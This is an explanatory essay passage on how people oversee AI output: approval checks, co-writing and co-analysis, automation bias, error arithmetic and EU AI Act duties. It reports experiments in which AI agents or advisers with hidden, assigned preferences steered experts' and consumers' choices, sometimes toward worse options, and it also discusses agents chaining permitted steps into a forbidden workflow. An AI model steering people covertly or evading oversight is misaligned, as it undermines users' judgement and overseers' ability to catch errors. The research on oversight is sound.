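Approval is a real check when the approver can compare the AI's output with something else and has the knowledge, time and power to act on a difference. When the output is a plan for a coding task, the user can often compare it with what she wanted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session but only 20% of those about how to do it. This may be why users reject so many more plans than commands. A good plan can still be carried out badly, however, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

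The benefit office has to compare the draft with Daniel's file. The official could record what the medical evidence shows about walking before she opens the draft. If the office cannot do this for every claim, it could start with refusals, where a mistake does the most harm.

Knowledge of the subject also matters. In coding sessions that ran into trouble, people Anthropic's classifier rated as novices reached a verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for those it rated as experts. The classifier counted correcting the agent as a sign of expertise, so the measures of expertise and success overlap and the gap may be exaggerated. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that approvers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Officials could assess a few claims from scratch each week, which would maintain their skill and remind them what a careful assessment looks like.

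Each approval request should also cover enough of the work for the approver to understand its effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses agents whose steps are each allowed but together do something forbidden. For example, an agent may be allowed to copy a customer list into a report and to email the report, but doing both can leak the list. An approver who sees one step at a time is unlikely to notice the problem. It would help to show her related actions together, along with what they will change and whether she can undo the changes.

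Finally, rejecting a draft must not put the approver at a disadvantage. If the office sets a target of 40 claims a day, an official can meet it by signing everything but will miss it after spending forty minutes on one file. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. Researchers have tested few of these measures on people approving an agent's work, so an office that adopts them should plant errors to check whether they help.

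## When person and AI produce the work together

An official who writes guidance with a chatbot over an afternoon may never reach a point where she has something definite to accept or reject, as she would when approving a draft. She asks for an outline and keeps most of it, rewrites a paragraph, takes a suggested phrase and asks how another office words its rules. Most of her small choices to accept the chatbot's output are sensible, and none of them looks like handing over a decision.

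They can still add up. Suppose one exchange in 50 introduces a mistake that she doesn't notice. After 20 exchanges, the chance that she has missed at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. This calculation treats the exchanges as independent, but she may correct an early mistake later, or write three more paragraphs that depend on it.

She also has no unaided answer to compare with the result, because her view of the guidance took shape during the conversation. If one of the chatbot's arguments convinced her, she may later sincerely give it as her own reason. An auditor who interviews her will find that the text matches her opinion, which looks like good evidence that she made the decision herself.

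### Three ways of using the same chatbot

People with the same AI tool and the same task may end up in different arrangements. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, led by Steven Randazzo, of 244 junior associates and consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 interactions with GPT-4, about 20 per person.

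The consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands to invest in. As Walsh explains in *3 ways to use AI*, they worked from interview notes and business data and wrote a memo to the chief executive. The researchers scored each memo on whether it recommended the right brand and how persuasive it was. Nobody told the consultants how to use the AI, and they settled into three styles.

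| Group | Share | How they worked | Closest type of arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Constant exchange with the AI on every part of the task | Integrated co-production |
| Centaurs | 14% | Their own analysis, with AI help on chosen subtasks | Advisory use or divided work |
| Self-automators | 27% | The whole task in one or two prompts | Delegation |

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a "centaur" who asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. A "self-automator" would have pasted in all the data and asked for the answer. Of the self-automators, 44% submitted the AI's output unchanged, and the others made only superficial edits.

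Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Cyborgs' memos were about as persuasive but less often correct, so a chief executive could not have relied on the quality of the writing to decide which to believe.

The cyborgs were careful to break the task into steps, push back on the AI's claims and ask it to check its own work. Some still ended up with a wrong answer because the AI confidently justified it when they asked for a check. Asking the same model again is a weak test, since whatever caused the first error may well cause it again. The centaur with the spreadsheet could compare the AI's answer with a number that did not come from the AI.

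The consultants chose their own style of working with AI, so the differences in accuracy may reflect the people more than the style. Someone who is good at analysis may use AI sparingly because she doesn't need much help, and she might have picked the right brand whatever style she used. Someone who finds the task difficult may lean on the AI throughout. Only an experiment that assigned styles at random could separate the effect of the style from the differences between people. The results therefore give limited support to Candelon and colleagues' recommendation that staff work like centaurs on high-stakes decisions that need accuracy.

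The centaurs were also a small group of about 34 people, so the margin of error on their accuracy could be as wide as 17 percentage points either way. Candelon and colleagues rank the groups without saying how far apart they were. The ranking also depends on the model's accuracy. If GPT-4 had nearly always picked the right brand, the self-automators might have come first.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* found a similar trade-off with an AI agent. In this 2026 study, 20 professionals thought aloud while taking a data-science test that a large US company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. The sample was very small, and these participants also chose how much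 to delegate, but the pattern is at least not limited to GPT-4.

An organisation would struggle to tell these styles apart from its usage records. Candelon and colleagues point out that a self-automator who accepts the first draft and a cyborg who accepts the fifteenth can have the same acceptance rate. The organisation could distinguish them by reading the full transcripts, but it still could not tell which of the cyborg's opinions came from the AI.

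### The coin-flip trial

To measure that influence, researchers have to vary what the AI favours. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin did so in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), a randomised trial with 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference (using statistics to work out what causes what). In their summary, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), they say they wanted to test the assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

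The analysts worked for about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offers its members. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), about 40% of the members had signed up, and the board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity, which left the analysts with four choices to make before recommending anything.

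| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time between enrolled and other farms | Compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight farms | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |

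A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the options can give different answers. For example, advice that persuades farmers to buy more fertiliser might raise yield per hectare but lower yield per dollar spent. Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to take it across the board's threshold.

For each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences.

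On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have chosen it 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Both figures would result if the agent's preference settled 72% of the decisions and, by chance, matched the analyst's own choice in half of the remaining 28%.

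| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen on the four analytical decisions | 72 percentage points | Below 0.001 |
| Switching after already taking a side | 53 percentage points | Below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 percentage points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 percentage points | 0.110 |

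Much of this influence probably met little resistance. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts may not have had an opinion yet. On 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also changed minds. When an analyst had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed, compared with about 7% if it agreed.

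Neither research experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. However, a trial with 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts. The trial also did not compare experts with novices, because all the participants had passed a test of causal inference.

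The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance. But the agent may still have influenced the recommendation through earlier decisions. By the time the analysts reached the recommendation, they had an estimate and the board had set a threshold, so there was less left to argue about. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

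This result casts doubt on a common way of sharing work with AI, in which the person decides what to do and gives the AI a lot of control over how to do it. Candelon and colleagues describe cyborgs as working this way, and Anthropic found a similar division in coding sessions. In the trial, decisions about how to do the analysis largely determined its conclusion. An official who decides that the guidance should cover mobility but lets the chatbot decide how to measure it may have handed over the more important decision.

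The trial also fits the prediction that early influence lasts longer in co-production because people build on it. But it does not test that prediction directly, because the early and late decisions were different and neither involved a mistake.

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan before collecting data stops researchers from choosing, even unintentionally, the analysis that gives the most striking result. The late registration matters little for the main finding, because a 72-point effect is too large for the choice of analysis to explain. Smaller effects warrant more caution, and the 82% figure warrants the most because it was exploratory.

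The effect may also be different in ordinary work. The agent had instructions to take a side, the data were synthetic, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. People who know farming well might have had firmer views about how to measure a farm's productivity. Just under a third of the analysts also had two years' experience or less in analysis.

### Why deference is not always error

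Neither option was wrong in these decisions, so the 86% does not measure over-reliance. An analyst who chose yield per hectare because the agent favoured it deferred to the agent but made no error.

Deferring to the agent may even have been reasonable. If two options seem equally good and a colleague prefers one, going along saves time and has no apparent downside. Herdagdelen and colleagues cannot tell whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply deferred to it.

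The harm appears only when someone uses the result. The board hired an analyst partly for her judgement about which choices suited the cooperative, and her name on the report suggests that she used it. If a coin flip settled those choices, the board received a sound calculation based on priorities that nobody had really considered. Turner (2026) argues in *AI advice and expert judgment* that, in data analysis generally, the code and arithmetic can be correct while the conclusion depends on decisions the analyst barely thought about.

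Outside the experiment, an agent's preferences don't vary at random. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Random choices would produce any particular combination about 3% of the time, because five decisions with two options each have 32 combinations. Teams that deferred to this agent as the analysts did would therefore probably reach similar conclusions, and their agreement would only weakly confirm them. Human analysts also share habits, so some of this agreement would exist without AI.

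Only one registered result in the trial bears on whether people would be as easily led towards a clearly worse option. The agent's preference seemed to make analysts more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, which is closer to a real mistake, but the 23-point effect could be due to chance.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with advice by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, which Nonalgorithmic describes in *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The 233 participants rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers had designed one option in each decision to be best. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight times. More than three-quarters of the people who consulted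 them still called them helpful.

The participants were ordinary people taking advice, so the effect may not be the same size for professionals producing an analysis. But the experiment shows that AI influence can be strong even when the options are not equally good. The advisers' aim was also hidden, as the agent's instructions were in the coin-flip trial, so participants had no particular reason to be suspicious.

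### The analysts who worked without the agent

The trial gives some reason to keep the agent. Eleven other analysts did the same task without AI, and 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, according to IT之家. The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65.

The percentages correspond to about six analysts out of 11 and three out of 50. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small groups. However, 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI, so the trial did not assign them at random. They may have been less skilled at coding, less motivated or different in some way that nobody measured. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the agent reduced mistakes.

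If even part of the difference is real, organisations face a trade-off. The agent would reduce the errors that a reviewer can find, such as a bug or an invalid method, but it would also take over choices that a reviewer has no reason to question. An audit that counted only errors would make the arrangement look good and miss the loss of independent judgement.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

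Experiments on writing show that an AI can influence what people think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant configured to argue that it is good, and others with one configured to argue that it is bad. Participants then completed a survey about their own attitudes, and 500 independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts.

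The assistant's opinion affected both the posts and the survey answers. Someone in a hurry may accept a suggested sentence without believing it, but that could explain only the effect on the posts, because the survey was separate and offered no suggestions.

People may have changed their views because they read the assistant's arguments or because they had just written a post containing them. Either way, asking the writer afterwards whether she agrees with the text is a poor check, since writing it may have changed her mind. The survey followed the writing task, so the change may also have worn off within days.

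The writers in this experiment were not experts, and most probably had little reason to care what their posts said. *Reactive Writers* reports similar findings, which suggests that the pattern persists with newer models than the early ones Jakesch and colleagues studied. The coin-flip trial found it among professionals who had a report to deliver, though the trial measured their choices and explanations, not whether their beliefs changed permanently.

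### When the conclusion feels like one's own

After the coin-flip trial, 52% of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

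新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, who called this a classic case of subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because the agent made its arguments openly and the analysts could have asked for the other side. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose differently, so its influence came from presenting only one side.

The figures on explanations also need careful interpretation. Some of the 77% may have repeated an argument they already knew, since an analyst who had always preferred to compare changes over time would probably have given the same standard argument as the agent. This doesn't explain the nearly identical wording, though. People who have to justify a choice also usually give reasons without saying where they first heard them, just as they often leave out a colleague's name.

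Barely more than half of the analysts (52%) claimed the result as their own, and some feeling of ownership was justified because they had done real work on the report. In practice, though, analysts cannot tell from that feeling which decisions the agent made.

People may deny an influence even when researchers can demonstrate it. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and undergraduates saw property listings with manipulated prices. The prices anchored the agents' valuations as strongly as the students', even though the agents had seven to nine years' experience on average. The students admitted the price had influenced them, while the agents largely insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

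This weakens one of the simpler checks on co-produced work. Peh and colleagues switch off the AI and question the person about what they have produced, which should expose someone who has pasted in a report without understanding it. But the analysts in the coin-flip trial could recall most of their decisions accurately and give good reasons for them, so they might have passed such a test easily by using the agent's arguments.

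### What might reduce the influence

Herdagdelen and colleagues propose several remedies but do not test them. One is for agents to present the strongest argument for each option. This should help with the one-sidedness to which Herdagdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence. But an agent can still argue one side better than the other, and the option it presents first could anchor the person's judgment.

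The closest test so far is Xu and colleagues' experiment with a model's two most likely answers. People gained little when the model's main answer was wrong. That result may not apply to judgement calls, where the analyst is meant to choose for reasons that fit her client rather than find a correct answer. Arguing both sides therefore remains plausible but lacks direct evidence.

Another proposal is for the agent to ask for the user's view before giving its own. This resembles cognitive forcing, which had mixed results when researchers tested it with AI advice. Results from the coin-flip trial tentatively suggest that it could help a little. Analysts followed the agent 86% of the time overall, but 60% of the time, still a majority, when it contradicted a side they had already taken. Those who took a side may have known or cared more about the decision, so having a view first may not be what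 made them resist.

Asking for the user's view first could also replace one problem with another. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When your AI knows you too well* (2026) warns that assistants may adopt a user's framing of a question and play down inconvenient evidence. An official who tells a chatbot that she favours strict guidance could get a well-written case for strictness and take it as independent support. KIberblick suggests noting one's preference before writing the first prompt. This would record an unaided answer without revealing it to the agent, although a preference noted in ten seconds may be of little use.

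Herdagdelen and colleagues also propose making decision points more visible during the work. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to identify each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, likewise argues that someone who hands over a data analysis needs to understand which methods the agent used. This is sensible, but the analysts in the trial mostly knew which methods they had used and seem to have lacked a reason to consider the alternatives.

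Showing how each alternative changes the result would give them one. The trial's four analytical choices allow 16 combinations, and an agent could run all of them. If the service clears the board's threshold in 15, the choices hardly matter and the analyst can safely accept the agent's preference. If it clears the threshold in only eight, she has to decide which measure suits the cooperative, or tell the board that the answer depends on how it defines productivity. This remedy works only for choices that someone has identified, and it is harder to apply to a piece of writing than to a calculation.

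Kellogg, who helped study the consultants, suggests in Walsh's article that companies could display the AI's uncertainty or make people answer a few questions before starting a conversation, but the study tested neither idea. In Buçinca's experiment, a warning that the AI was unsure made no significant difference. It would probably help even less with judgement calls, because an agent's uncertainty about its calculations can be low even when the choice of what to calculate is still open.

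A benefit office could test any of these remedies by repeating the coin-flip design and giving half of its officials the remedy. It should use old policy questions, because a randomly chosen preference in live guidance could cause real claimants to lose benefits. If the chatbot's preference moved choices by 70 percentage points without the remedy and 30 with it, the remedy would have removed more than half of the influence. The office should also count ordinary mistakes in both groups, in case officials who resist the chatbot's preferences also reject its useful corrections.

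## Choosing an arrangement and keeping it as chosen

Once the benefit office can measure over-reliance, it has to decide which arrangement to use for each task. It should first consider who makes which errors and who is in a position to notice them, rather than what the software can do or how much human involvement would reassure the public, because the number of wrong decisions that reach claimants depends on who makes and who can catch the errors.

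### What to find out before choosing

The first consideration is how much harm a missed error could do, because that determines how much checking is worthwhile. If the software sends a reminder to an old address, someone can send another, but if it wrongly refuses Daniel's claim, he may go without support for months.

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, assign roles to AI according to a task's risk and complexity. They would have the AI work alone on simple, low-risk tasks. On complex, high-risk tasks, a person leads and the AI challenges her decisions, which requires her to decide first. For simple, high-risk tasks such as dispensing medication, they recommend strict human oversight. That may amount to a person approving the AI's output, and she can miss most of its errors.

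They also argue that leaving AI out entirely is never justified, but a healthcare study they cite, by Dai and Singh, suggests otherwise. AI worked best as a gatekeeper for low-risk patients and as a second opinion, after a specialist, for high-risk ones. For some patients in between, whose cases were the most uncertain, it was best not to use AI at all.

The office then needs to know how accurate the software and the officials are when each works alone on the same claims. If the software is far more accurate, giving officials the final say can add errors. Until there are test results, the criteria that Irons and colleagues collected give some idea of where AI will be weak, such as tasks that people do differently each time, situations that change partway through, and work that depends on knowledge experts have never written down. Much of this research concerns older, rule-based systems, so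 a test on real claims is better evidence.

Accurate officials and accurate software can still make a poor combination if they make many of the same errors. The office can count these shared errors on its test claims, provided the officials assess the claims without seeing the software's output.

The time and effort that checking takes affect whether staff will do it. Irons and colleagues note that people find AI errors harder to identify and correct as tasks become more complex. They add that when an organisation needs to handle far more cases, every option leaves some of them without human intervention. It is better to choose those cases deliberately than to let overworked staff choose them by accident.

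Finally, the office should ask whether the task has a correct answer. Guidance can be strict or lenient without being wrong, so nobody can calculate how accurate the officials and the software are or how far their errors overlap. Co-production may suit this kind of work, especially when neither the person nor the AI has a ready solution, but the coin-flip trial suggests that the AI may make many of the choices.

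### Whether people and AI do better together

Organisations often combine people with AI because they expect the pair to do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this expectation with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports its results in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

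Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second comparison is slightly too strict, because chance partly determines which of the two looks better in a given experiment. The results also varied greatly with the task and the people.

| Experiments in which | Pair compared with the better party alone (g) |
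|---|---|
| People chose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created open-ended content | +0.19 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creating comes from only 34 results and could be chance, so it is a weak reason to use AI mainly for writing and design. The statistical evidence for a difference between deciding and creating is stronger than the evidence for the gain itself.

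Whether the person or the AI is better alone seems to matter more. In one set of experiments, an AI system was 73% accurate at both classifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. Working alone, people were 81% accurate on the birds, and with the AI they reached 90%. On the hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

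People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in this meta-analysis, so it provides little evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. They showed a small gain that could easily be due to chance.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. Later evidence gives little support for taking this as a sign that people were getting better results from newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced the loss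 to −0.20.

In these newer studies, AI clearly outperformed people on decisions, while the two did about equally well on creative tasks. The earlier contrast between deciding and creating may therefore partly reflect who was better at the task. Pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different subtasks. This favours dividing the work, but the experiments differed in other ways that could explain the result.

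AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The comparison with the better party uses just 54 experiments, because most studies never measured the AI alone.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026) report more hopeful results for conversation in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models. The weaker model scored 39% alone, compared with the people's 55.5%, yet talking to it raised their accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone.

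Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. This result is some reason to let officials question the software when a claim has a correct answer.

The two results are not directly comparable. A model that fails a question alone may get it right after a person rephrases it or supplies a missing step. In the advice experiment, people did worse on questions where the AI had actually given them a wrong answer. The tasks and participants also differed, so a fair test would randomly assign people to conversation or one-way advice on the same questions.

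### Why accurate advice can make decisions worse

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why good advice can do harm, based on correlation neglect, the tendency to treat two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence.

Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient using independent evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI uses the same X-ray as the doctor and always reaches the same conclusion, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who overlooks this could believe that the patient is very likely to be ill and start a needless treatment.

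The model describes a person estimating an unknown quantity from many small clues. The person has some of the clues and the AI has some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each source also has a precision, which increases with the number of clues. It is τ₀ for general background knowledge, τₕ for the person and τₐ for the AI. The expected squared errors are:

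- Person alone: 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τₕ)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τₐ)
- Person with AI: 1 ÷ T + 2λτₐ ÷ T², where T = τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ

The term 1 ÷ T is the error the person would make if the two sources were independent. The rest is the error added by overlap, because shared clues provide no new information and the person counts them twice.

Amin and colleagues use these formulas to define four regimes. In augmentation, the person does better with the AI than without it. In impairment, the person does worse with the AI and should work alone. In automation, the AI alone does best. In complementarity, the two together do better than either alone. Augmentation can coexist with automation, since the AI may help a person and still be more accurate alone.

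The table shows which option is best as the AI improves, assuming the person's clues and the background knowledge each have a precision of 1.

| AI's clues that the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | AI precision below 0.68 | From 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | AI precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

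When the overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps. When it is above 75% in this example, the pair is never the best option. Between these values, an organisation could rightly reject a weak tool, benefit from a better version, and later find that an even better one does best alone.

The more expert a person is, the better an AI must be to help her, and it must be better still before it should replace her. The overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, unless the AI gains a new source of evidence, such as a sensor, or people start looking at different evidence. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI to predict what people miss. A benefit office could have the software mark which of its reasons come from documents the official has already read.

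Reducing correlation neglect would also help. In the model, when a person correctly allows for overlap, the pair never does worse than the person or the AI alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best option if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This assumes that the AI can keep gaining clues, but it might run out of accessible evidence first, for example if a diagnosis depends on what a doctor notices at the bedside. The model also assumes that people know exactly how precise the AI is, which was not true of most participants in the heart-sound trial. They did not test the model on data, and they leave measuring overlap in practice to future work. An office can use the model to work out what to look for, but not to determine the point at which officials should stop deciding claims.

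### A comparison on 10,000 cases

Errors are easier to count than clues. In a hypothetical example of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, the AI alone gets 500 wrong and a person alone gets 1,000 wrong.

Under an approval arrangement, suppose the person catches 20% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct answers. She removes 100 errors and adds 95, leaving 495 in total.

With independent reading, the person answers every case without seeing the AI's answer, and a second person settles disagreements with 80% accuracy. Shared errors never reach the second person, so:

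Wrong decisions = shared errors + 20% × disagreements

If the AI and the person share 50 errors, only the AI is wrong in 450 cases and only the person is wrong in 950. They therefore disagree in 1,400 cases, of which the second person gets 280 wrong. Adding the 50 shared errors gives 330 wrong decisions. If they share 250 errors, there are 1,000 disagreements and 450 wrong decisions.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Human work |
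|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 500 | None |
| Person alone | 1,000 | 10,000 readings |
| Approval | 495 | 10,000 checks |
| Independent reading, 50 shared errors | 330 | 10,000 readings and 1,400 arbitrations |
| Independent reading, 250 shared errors | 450 | 10,000 readings and 1,000 arbitrations |

By chance alone, the person would also get wrong 10% of the 500 cases that the AI gets wrong, which makes 50 shared errors. The overlap is likely to be larger if the same cases are hard for both.

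Approval has almost no effect here, even though a person looks at every case. If she caught less than 19% of the AI's errors, she would introduce more errors than she corrected. She would have to catch 53% to bring the total down to the 330 errors made with independent reading, assuming she overturned no more correct answers.

The amount of human work depends on how long each step takes. Suppose a check takes two minutes, a reading 10 and an arbitration 15. Approval then takes 333 hours and prevents five errors, or about 67 hours per error. Independent reading takes about 2,000 hours whether 50 or 250 errors are shared, which is about 12 hours per error prevented if 50 are shared and 38 if 250 are. Approval therefore takes less time in total than independent reading, but more time per error prevented.

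The office could save time by using independent reading only for the 2,000 cases on which the AI is least confident. Suppose these cases include 300 of the AI's errors, 400 of the person's and 40 of the 50 that they share. The office would then make 364 wrong decisions, only 34 more than with full independent reading, and would need about a quarter of the human work. This works only if low confidence identifies the AI's errors, which it did not do for the deception questions that Xu and colleagues tested.

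Arbitration beats the AI alone only if the arbitrator is right more often than the AI in disputed cases. If 50 of the AI's 500 errors are shared, the AI is right in 68% of disputed cases, so an arbitrator who is 80% accurate helps. If an upgrade cuts the AI's errors to 100, ten of them shared, the AI would be right in 92% of disputed cases. The same arbitrator would then leave 226 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as the AI alone. An office should therefore repeat the comparison after every major upgrade.

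The office should also make separate tables for wrong refusals and wrong awards, since it might accept more wrong awards in return for fewer wrong refusals.

### How one arrangement turns into another

An office can choose its arrangement carefully and still end up with a different one. Suppose an official assesses 11 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which gives her about 41 minutes for each. Her use of the software is advisory: she reads the file and records her view, then looks at the software's recommendation.

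The number of claims then doubles without any new staff, so she has about 20 minutes for each. She now approves the software's answer, starting from its recommendation and checking the file for anything that contradicts it. When the load reaches 60 claims a day, she has seven and a half minutes for each sixty-page file. She has then delegated the decision to the software, and she only corrects the wording of the letter and signs it.

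*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes a similar slide in education and science. As AI produces more hypotheses and recommendations, teachers and researchers may start to verify them passively and eventually approve them without checking. The paper synthesizes earlier research and reports no new measurements, so it does not establish how common the slide is or how quickly it happens.

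Divided work can also drift. If managers respond to each backlog by letting the software settle slightly less certain claims, the share of claims that no official sees will grow, even though each change looks minor.

Offices already record much of what they need to detect drift, but each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What would suggest drift | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
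| Review time | Officials spend less time than it takes to read the key pages | They read the file outside the system |
| Files opened | More decisions come from the draft alone | The draft reproduces the key pages |
| Edit rate | Officials change only wording, or nothing | The drafts have improved |
| Override rate | Overrides fall while the software's error rate stays the same | Officials reject fewer correct answers |

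Average review times can hide drift. If an official spends an hour on each of five difficult claims and one minute on each of 55 others, her average is about six minutes. The office should look at the whole distribution, particularly at quick decisions on long files.

The override rate is more useful alongside an independent audit of the software's error rate:

Largest possible share of errors caught = override rate ÷ software's error rate

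In the approval example, the person overrides 195 of 10,000 answers, or 1.95%, and the AI is wrong in 5%. Even if every override were right, she would catch at most 39% of the errors. She catches only 20%, because nearly half of her overrides are mistakes. If the override rate fell to 0.5%, she could catch at most 10%. Tests with planted errors can measure the share she actually catches.

The office should decide in advance how it will respond to these signs. It could set a maximum number of claims per official and name someone with the power to stop new work when caseloads exceed it. If it can't afford enough staff, it could let the software settle claims where mistakes do little harm, audit a sample of those claims, and give officials more time for the others. Waiting makes drift harder to reverse, because officials who no longer assess claims lose the skill.

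### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers high-risk systems such as the benefit office's software. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware that they may over-rely on the output, understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much a provider has to do.

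The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including benefit decisions. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices.

Systems already in use on the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefit office that installs its software before December 2027 and leaves the design largely unchanged could therefore have until 2030 to comply.

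The amendments also weakened a related duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. An office may find it easier to show that it ran a course than to show that its staff can catch the software's mistakes.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, which does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it does not decide how many claims each official handles. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. An inspector can check that the warning exists, but not whether an official had it in mind when she signed a refusal.

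Article 14 comes closest to prescribing an arrangement in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Separate verification should be better than two people checking together, since a second crew member made no measurable difference in Skitka's experiment. But both people start from the system's proposed match, so they may still make the same mistake.

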